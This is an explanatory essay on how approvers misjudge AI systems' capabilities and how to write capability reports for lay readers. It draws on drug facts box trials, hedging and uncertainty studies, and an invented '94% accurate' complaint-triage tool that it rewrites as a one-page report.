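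Test scores can become very misleading during a slow purchase. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate rose from about 2.5% to about 41% in 13 months, a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds on another task grew at the same pace, and a committee tested a system that succeeded 10% of the time, its successor six months later would succeed about 34% of the time. Two scores are too few to establish a steady rate, and other tasks may improve much more slowly. But a committee that takes six months to decide should repeat its test before it votes.

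Evidence about people probably stays accurate longer than evidence about models. The people who left symptoms out of their messages to medical chatbots might do the same with a newer one. An approver who turns a system down should therefore record why it failed. If the model couldn't do the task, the approver should set a date to test again, but a new model may not help if the problem was that staff ignored correct answers.

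### Testing the wrong version

An organisation that tests an old or weak model can underestimate what current AI can do. In the same set of Remote Labor Index results, Anthropic reported scores of about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company that tried either one and treated the result as the limit of current AI would have underestimated Fable 5.2 by half.

Poor instructions and missing tools can also hide what a model can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programming score, for example, rose by 8 points when it was run with different software. Suppose the superintendent of the hypothetical district pastes 20 parents' emails into a free chatbot with the instruction "reply to this", and eight of the replies are wrong. Four give the wrong term dates because the chatbot has no calendar, two break a rule nobody gave it, and two misread the email.

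The superintendent measured 60% accuracy, but only the two misread emails are good evidence of a weakness in the model. A product with the calendar and the rule might get 18 of the 20 right. The superintendent should rerun the test to check this, because a model can have the right calendar and still misread it.

The opposite mistake is to test a better version than staff will use. If the district plans to let clerks type short requests into the free chatbot, 60% is the right estimate. The test should use the model, settings and tools that staff will have.

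Workers may also form a low opinion of AI from light or clumsy use. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the software company GoTo in which 62% of employees called AI significantly overhyped, while 86% admitted they weren't using AI tools to their full potential. It also cites a 2026 report by WalkMe, another software company, in which 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done tasks by hand in the previous month, and another 33% had not used AI at all.

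These surveys are only indirect evidence of a gap between casual and expert users. They don't show that the casual users were wrong, since someone who bypassed a tool may have found it slower. Experts' views aren't a reliable standard either, since some of the technical workers METR surveyed overstated their gains, while Cotra's forecasts were too cautious. An approver who hears opposite opinions from an enthusiast and a sceptic in the same office should ask which version each used, and for what.

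### Which error is more common

The experiments don't settle whether approvers overestimate or underestimate AI more often. *In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

Other volunteers overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, but they also underrated models described as weaker than they were and underused a system they could tell was good. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, people expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

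The answer can also change even if the person and their belief stay the same. Suppose the superintendent expects an email system to be right 90% of the time, so refuses to let it send replies that no one has checked. The table compares refusing with letting the system send the replies, using the earlier invented figures and an assumed upgrade.

| Emails | True reliability | The superintendent's estimate | Effect of refusing, per 100 emails |
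|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated, today | 55% | 35 points too high | Avoids losing 8,000 minutes |
| Simple, today | 95% | 5 points too low | None, because the system would only break even |
| Simple, after an upgrade | 99% | 9 points too low | Gives up 800 minutes |

The superintendent overestimates the system on one kind of email and underestimates it on the other, and the underestimate does no harm until the upgrade. The effect of an error also depends on the decision being made. If the question were whether clerks should use the system to draft replies to simple emails, an estimate of 90% would lead to the same answer as the true figure of 95%.

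Qi and Wang argue that overestimation is the more dangerous error once workers have an AI tool. In their mathematical model, a worker divides limited time among projects. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly spends less time on each project and completes more of them. A worker who overestimates it spends too little time on each, so more projects fail, and a better AI can reduce total output. A worker who underestimates it spends too much time on each project and benefits from improvements more slowly.

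This result is theoretical and assumes that the worker already has the AI. An approver who refuses to buy a useful system gives up its entire benefit, and improving the system doesn't help until someone reconsiders the refusal.

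## How to write a capability report that calibrates lay readers

A good capability report moves readers' expectations towards the system's real performance, whether they started too high or too low. A report that only makes readers more cautious will help approvers who expect too much of the system but harm those who expect too little. Researchers have run few tests of such reports for AI, but they have run large ones for medicines, where people also have to judge a product from figures its maker supplies.

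### One-page summaries of medicines

A true figure can mislead patients as easily as it can mislead software buyers. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) quotes an advertisement promising that Lipitor "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". The claim is accurate, since the four-year risk fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, but about 77 people would have to take the drug for four years for one of them to avoid a stroke.

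Schwartz and Woloshin designed an alternative, the *drug facts box*, a one-page table showing the percentage of people who had each good or bad outcome with and without the drug. KFF Health News' *Study Researches Ways of Getting Drug Information to Consumers* reports that the boxes in one study also gave the year of approval and alternative treatments.

The table shows results from trials that randomly assigned people to different versions of the information. The first three rows compare boxes to standard advertising. The last two compare boxes with and without a short explanation.

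| What readers managed to do | With the box or explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two heartburn drugs | 68% | 31% |
| Recognise that one drug was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Identify how much a drug cut the risk of heart attack | 72% | 9% |
| Choose a drug that prevents heart attacks over one that only lowers cholesterol | 71% | 59% |
| Choose an older drug over an equally effective new one | 53% | 34% |

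The second and third rows come from Dartmouth Medicine. It also reports that in the heart-drug trial, 65% of the people who saw no box overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

The cholesterol result is the most relevant to AI. Doctors care about cholesterol mainly because it is linked to heart attacks, just as a hospital cares about a benchmark score only if it is linked to good clinical notes. A few sentences explaining the difference between lowering cholesterol and preventing heart attacks raised the share of people who chose the better drug by 12 percentage points, though 29% still picked the one with no proven effect on heart attacks.

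Dartmouth Medicine reports that in an earlier test with 274 volunteers, 89% could find the percentage of women who got a blood clot while taking a breast cancer drug, but only 71% could work out the difference in cancer rates between two groups. Writers of capability reports should therefore do the subtraction for their readers.

The people who ran most of these trials had invented the fact box and owned shares in Informulary, a company they had co-founded. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* notes that a guideline on health information made no clear recommendation because it found only two small trials comparing fact boxes with other formats. The participants were also members of the public making hypothetical choices. Still, the gains in understanding were very large, and reading a table of outcomes is much the same task for a superintendent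 as for a patient.

### Counts, ranges and error tables

Psychologists have long recommended *natural frequencies*, which are counts that keep the size of the original group in view, such as "Of 1,000 patients, 20 are ill, and the test flags 18 of them." In a 1995 experiment by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, people had to work out the chance that someone with a positive test was ill. They reasoned correctly in 16% of problems that used probabilities and 46% of those that used counts. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found lower success rates, about 4% with probabilities and 24% with counts. Counts help a lot, but most readers still get the answer wrong, so it is safer to print the answer too.

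Schwartz and Woloshin, however, found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with counts, and sometimes better, and they now use percentages alone. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. A patient reading a facts box only has to compare two percentages. Counts help when someone reads that a tool catches 40% of urgent complaints and wants to know how many of its alerts will be urgent, because the 40% is a share of urgent complaints, not of alerts.

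Giving a range around a number does not seem to reduce readers' trust in the writer much. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people and found that admitting uncertainty about a fact reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when they expressed the uncertainty in words instead of numbers. Writing "between 14 and 27 out of 50" should therefore reduce trust less than writing "results may vary", and it gives the reader more information.

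The usual way to present errors is a *confusion matrix*, a table that sorts cases by what was true and what the system predicted. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) redesigned these tables for lay readers in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*. The designs that showed people in which direction to read the data improved their understanding most. A report can do this by starting with all the cases, splitting them into urgent and not urgent, and then splitting each group by what the tool did. Ordinary error charts don't show a reading direction because they are typically designed for experts who want to improve the software, as Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019) point out in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*.

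### What people do with information about an AI's limits

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested how much detail about an AI's accuracy is useful. Its 272 online volunteers guessed whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most volunteers had advice from an AI that was right about 32 of the 40.

| What volunteers saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
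| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after learning that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and they gained less than two answers out of 40. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a test of all five groups together falls just short of significance before adjusting for age and practice scores. The result still makes sense, because only those two groups had any indication of which 8 predictions were wrong.

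The AI's accuracy figure for similar people can also mislead. The researchers chose cases so that this figure was too high for half of the AI's errors. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing a correctly low figure cut the odds that volunteers would follow a wrong prediction by about 45%, while seeing a wrongly high one raised those odds by about 88%. A report that gives separate accuracy figures for different kinds of case therefore needs enough test cases of each kind to make those figures reliable.

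*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of risk warnings with 500 American adults recruited online. Of these, 116 saw only the usual small-print disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 read a series of cards, each describing a risk of chatbots and giving an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some of this second group also read about how chatbots work and why the problems arise.

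The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about risks specific to health lowered it more than cards about general risks, but explaining the causes had no clear effect. People who read the cards were no more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85) than those who didn't (3.97), and the difference could easily be chance.

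Many participants wrote that they would verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. An approver who reacted the same way would know to be cautious but not what to do about it. Before reading any cards, the people who knew least about chatbots trusted them most, so some loss of trust was probably justified. The study did not measure whether anyone's decisions improved.

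The evidence on hedging (phrases such as "I'm not sure, but") is mixed. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, volunteers accepted a correct placement 49% of the time when the model's own uncertainty led it to hedge, compared with 87% when they saw the same message without the hedge.

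Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, found that hedges improved people's accuracy even when they were assigned at random and so gave no information about which answers were right. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI that was right on only four of the eight. For some people, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". These people agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time and were right 72.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% and 63.9% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

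These hedges helped because the AI was wrong so often that almost any reason to doubt it was useful. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people responded correctly 8.4 percentage points more often when a wrong answer was hedged, and 3.0 points less often when a right answer was hedged. If those rates held elsewhere, random hedging would help only when the AI is right less than about 74% of the time (8.4 ÷ 11.4). The estimates are rough, but they show why the same warning can improve decisions about a bad product and worsen them about a good one. People who never saw the AI had the highest accuracy, at 74.2%.

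A report should therefore link each limitation to cases the reader can recognise, as Ventura and colleagues' warning about distorted photographs did, and to an action the reader can take in those cases.

### Rewriting "94% accurate"

Suppose a vendor offers a city's housing department a tool that picks out urgent complaints, such as gas leaks and threats of violence, so that staff can deal with them the same day. The vendor advertises it as "94% accurate", based on a test on 1,000 complaints, of which 50 were urgent. The tool found 20 of the 50 and raised 30 false alarms. It was therefore right about 20 urgent complaints and 920 others, or 940 out of 1,000.

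If 50 of 1,000 complaints are urgent, a tool that never flagged anything would be right about the other 950 and score 95%. A tool that found 45 of the 50 urgent complaints and raised 55 false alarms would score 94%. Readers therefore can't tell from the advertised 94% whether a tool misses most urgent complaints or catches nearly all of them.

The department's audit team could replace the claim with a short report. All the details below are invented.

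> The department should not let this tool replace the morning reading, in which staff pick out urgent complaints. It should try the tool for three months as a second check after that reading. The audit team randomly chose 1,000 complaints that arrived between March and May 2026, none of which the vendor had seen. Two senior caseworkers read them without the tool and judged 50 to be urgent. The tool found 20 of these and missed 30, while staff doing the usual morning reading found 40 and missed 10. Of the 950 other complaints, the tool wrongly flagged 30 and staff wrongly flagged 20. This means that only 20 of the 50 complaints the tool flagged were urgent. An urgent complaint that nobody flags waits about five working days, while a false alarm takes staff ten minutes. The tool usually misses long complaints that mention a danger only in passing, which made up 19 of the 30 it missed. It found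 4 urgent complaints that staff had missed. Because the test included only 50 urgent complaints, the tool might find anywhere from 14 to 27 out of every 50 in a much larger test. The audit team tested version 3.2 with standard settings on 14 September 2026. The vendor lent the software but had no say in this report. The department should test again if the vendor releases a new version, and drop the second check if the trial finds fewer than 2 extra urgent complaints per 1,000.

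This takes about two minutes to read. It is longer than "94% accurate", but it gives an approver enough information to decide.

### What each part of the report is for

The report opens with the decision because the same results can count against one use of the tool and in favour of another. As a replacement for the morning reading, the tool would triple the number of missed emergencies, and an approver who saw only that result would reject it. As a second check, it would give staff up to 34 more complaints to read, 4 of them urgent. That comes to 340 minutes, or 85 minutes for each extra emergency found, which a housing department may consider a good use of staff time.

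The report explains where the cases came from because whoever chooses them can change the result without altering the software. In a vendor's test on 500 urgent complaints and 500 others, about 93% of the same tool's alerts would be correct, instead of 40%. The caseworkers had to judge urgency without the tool because otherwise they might have missed the same emergencies as the tool.

Counting missed emergencies and false alarms separately, with the consequences of each, lets readers apply their own values. One department may accept 30 false alarms to catch a single gas leak, and another may not have the staff. For a manager worried about emergencies, the report also states that the system found 20 of the 50 urgent complaints. For a clerk who has to decide whether to drop everything when an alert appears, it states that 20 of the 50 alerts were urgent. Clear labels are even more important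 here because the two figures are the same.

The comparison with staff serves the same purpose as the "without the drug" column in a facts box. Without this comparison, readers would compare the tool with perfection, as people did when they turned against a forecasting model that still outperformed them. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* reports that redesigned leaflets, including facts boxes, helped readers understand side effects better than standard ones did. The comparison also shows that similar overall accuracy can hide a large difference in missed emergencies. Staff would score 97%, only 3 points above the tool, but would miss a third as many emergencies.

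Describing the typical failure gives staff something to act on, as the figures for similar people did in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues. If the tool tends to miss dangers buried in long complaints, a supervisor can have someone read every complaint longer than a page. The report includes how many failures fit the pattern, 19 out of 30, so that readers don't assume the tool fails only in this way.

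The range of 14 to 27 out of 50 is a 95% confidence interval written in plain language. Even at 27, the tool would find far fewer emergencies than staff did, so more testing is unlikely to show that it can replace them. But the 4 extra emergencies are too few to show how useful the second check will be, so the report recommends a trial.

The version and date matter because AI companies often replace a model within months. The tester's name matters because vendors often report higher figures than outside testers, as Epic did. The last paragraph sets out in advance the conditions for changing the decision, as a good pilot does.

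The report leaves out how the tool works. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* found no clear benefit from explaining the mechanism behind a risk, and a reader with only two minutes needs other information more. An appendix can hold that explanation, along with the full results for each complaint.

### Documents for other readers

AI developers and standards bodies already publish several kinds of capability report. These contain much of the evidence that a report for approvers needs, but they are written for other readers.

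| Document | Main readers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developers and others who build with a model | Intended uses, test results for different groups and conditions, limitations |
| System card | Safety researchers, policymakers and technically informed customers | A developer's capability and safety tests of a new model |
| STREAM | Developers who publish results and outsiders who check them | How to report tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology |
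| NIST benchmark guidance | Technical staff who run automated tests of language models | How to choose a benchmark, run it and report the result |

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents to accompany trained models. They hoped policymakers and people affected by the models would use them too. But writers often skip the parts these readers need most. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, only 17.4% of model cards had anything in the section on bias, risks and limitations, according to a study cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*.

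System cards are much more detailed, and those for leading models can run to more than a hundred pages. But they describe a model in general, so a housing department won't find its own complaints or a comparison with its own staff in one.

STREAM (2025) is closer to the template above in some ways, since it asks developers to report how the model compares with humans and to explain how they reached their conclusions. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. NIST, the American standards agency, released its draft guidance for public comment in January 2026. Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card is also for specialists.

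None of these proposals included a test of whether lay readers draw the right conclusions from the resulting document. The closest thing to one is a 2022 study in which Crisan and colleagues interviewed people, including analysts who use machine learning at work without formal training in it, about interactive model cards. Interviews can show which parts of a card people find confusing, but not whether the card would help them make a better purchase.

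An approver's report can draw on these documents without replacing them. Schwartz and Woloshin took the figures for their boxes mainly from the reviews that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes before approving a drug. These reviews are thorough and public, but they typically run to hundreds of pages and have weak summaries. A system card could likewise be the main source for a one-page report on AI. The writer would still need local test results, because an AI system may work differently from one hospital to another, while a drug acts in much the same way in all of them.

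### Unread reports, dishonest vendors and needless refusals

The experiments don't show whether a busy approver would read a one-page report. The drug trials paid or asked people to read the boxes, and the health-risk cards made participants wait five seconds before moving on, but a superintendent can skip the page. The best approach is to assume that people will read only a sentence or two and to open with the recommendation. Each number should also include its own qualification. People who shared METR's time-horizon chart dropped the caveats printed beside it, but anyone who quotes "found 20 of the 50 urgent complaints" also reports the misses. An organisation can also make the page part of the form that the approver has to sign.

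Vendors will also try to make their products look good within whatever rules exist. Drug companies write their own labels, which the FDA reviews. Schwartz and Woloshin describe a cancer drug whose label warned that a higher, unapproved dose could damage the kidneys but did not mention that deaths in the trials rose from 19% to 33% at that dose. Articles about another drug, the antipsychotic Abilify, called it "well tolerated" although 25% of patients taking it developed severe restlessness, compared with 4% of those on a placebo. The articles also showed its benefit on graphs that displayed only 10 points of a 60-point scale. Neither the label nor the articles broke federal regulations.

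An AI vendor who knows that buyers look for missed emergencies could set the tool to flag 600 of 1,000 complaints and report that it found 49 of the 50 urgent ones. The template therefore requires the report to include false alarms as well as missed emergencies. A vendor could also define "urgent" narrowly, leave out complaints in Spanish, or run ten tests and report only the best. Schwartz and Woloshin wrote a handbook for the people who fill in their boxes, with rules for choosing which trials and outcomes to include, and had seven FDA reviewers try it out. A group of cities could write and test a similar handbook for AI reports, so that vendors no longer decide what goes in them.

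Rules like these make cheating harder but don't prevent it, so the buyer should choose the test cases and keep the result for each one. If the vendor must run the test, the buyer can recheck a small sample, as Workado's customers could have done. Even imperfect disclosure is worth having, since it helped volunteers choose better systems in an experiment by Erlei and colleagues.

Another worry is that honest caveats will scare approvers away from good products, while competitors with vaguer claims win the contracts. Some evidence supports this. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the AI in future at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. Their reluctance was sensible because the AI was right half the time, but nothing suggests that hedges from a good AI would have put them off less.

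Drug facts boxes list harms in detail, and people who saw them were still more likely to choose the better drug, which is encouraging for capability reports. The boxes put the benefits and harms of each option side by side. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* recommends this layout because patients, like regulators, have to weigh one against the other. On its own, a list of the 30 emergencies an AI tool missed would alarm most readers. If the report also shows that staff missed 10 and that the tool alone found 4, readers have grounds to refuse to let it replace staff but to try it alongside them. The report can omit caveats that apply to every AI product, such as "AI can make mistakes", because they don't help anyone choose between products.

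Buyers also have to ask every vendor for the same page, including the list of failures. If only the honest vendors include one, approvers may punish them for it.

### Testing a draft on readers

Writers are bad at judging whether their own reports are clear. A writer can start by sitting down with about five people who resemble the eventual readers and asking them to explain each sentence in their own words. This catches misreadings that no expert would expect. For example, one participant read a privacy example on the health-risk cards and concluded that the AI could pull up a real person's medical records.

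The next step is to test whether the report improves people's predictions. The housing department could run the tool on 20 new complaints that do not appear in the report and keep the results hidden. Half of the participants would read the draft report, and the other half would read only the vendor's claim. They would then see each complaint, learn whether it is urgent, and estimate the chance that the tool handled it correctly.

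A reader's *Brier score* is the average squared difference between their estimates and the results (1 if the tool was right, 0 if it was wrong). A lower score is better. Suppose 10 of the 20 complaints are urgent. The tool finds the 4 that state the danger plainly, misses the 6 where it is hard to spot, and handles the other 10 correctly.

| The reader's estimates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 94% for every complaint | 0.27 |
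| 50% for every complaint | 0.25 |
| 40% for urgent complaints, 97% for the others | 0.12 |
| 80% for urgent complaints that state the danger plainly, 15% for those that bury it, 97% for the others | 0.02 |

Someone who believes the advertised figure scores slightly worse than someone who answers 50% every time. Understanding the error counts produces most of the improvement (third row), and understanding the typical failure produces the rest (fourth row). If readers of the draft score about 0.12, they have probably understood the counts but not the description of what the tool misses, so the writer knows to revise that description.

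The sample includes far more urgent complaints than a normal week, because the tool makes most of its mistakes on those. With 30 readers in each group, and scores that typically vary by about 0.1 from reader to reader, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 0.05, which is small enough to detect a change from 0.27 to 0.12.

Better predictions don't guarantee better decisions, so the test should also ask readers what they would approve. It should include a second version of the report, for a tool that deserves approval, such as the one that finds 45 of 50 urgent complaints with 55 false alarms. That tool catches more emergencies than staff do, for about six hours of extra reading. The vendor's claim is "94% accurate" for both tools, so people who see only the claim can't tell them apart. Suppose 70% of them would let either tool replace the morning reading.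 If the reports cut that figure to 10% for the poor tool and leave it near 70% for the good one, they are helping people choose. If the figure falls to 10% for both, the reports are only frightening people, but this would look like a success if the survey measured only trust in the poor tool.

The test readers should be people who approve purchases, perhaps from other departments or neighbouring cities, because almost all the experiments on disclosure tested members of the public. They should get the report as they would at work, in a folder with the tender documents, ten minutes before a meeting. Some will not open it, and the department should count their answers too. The writer needs new readers after each revision, because the earlier ones may remember what the report was meant to convey.
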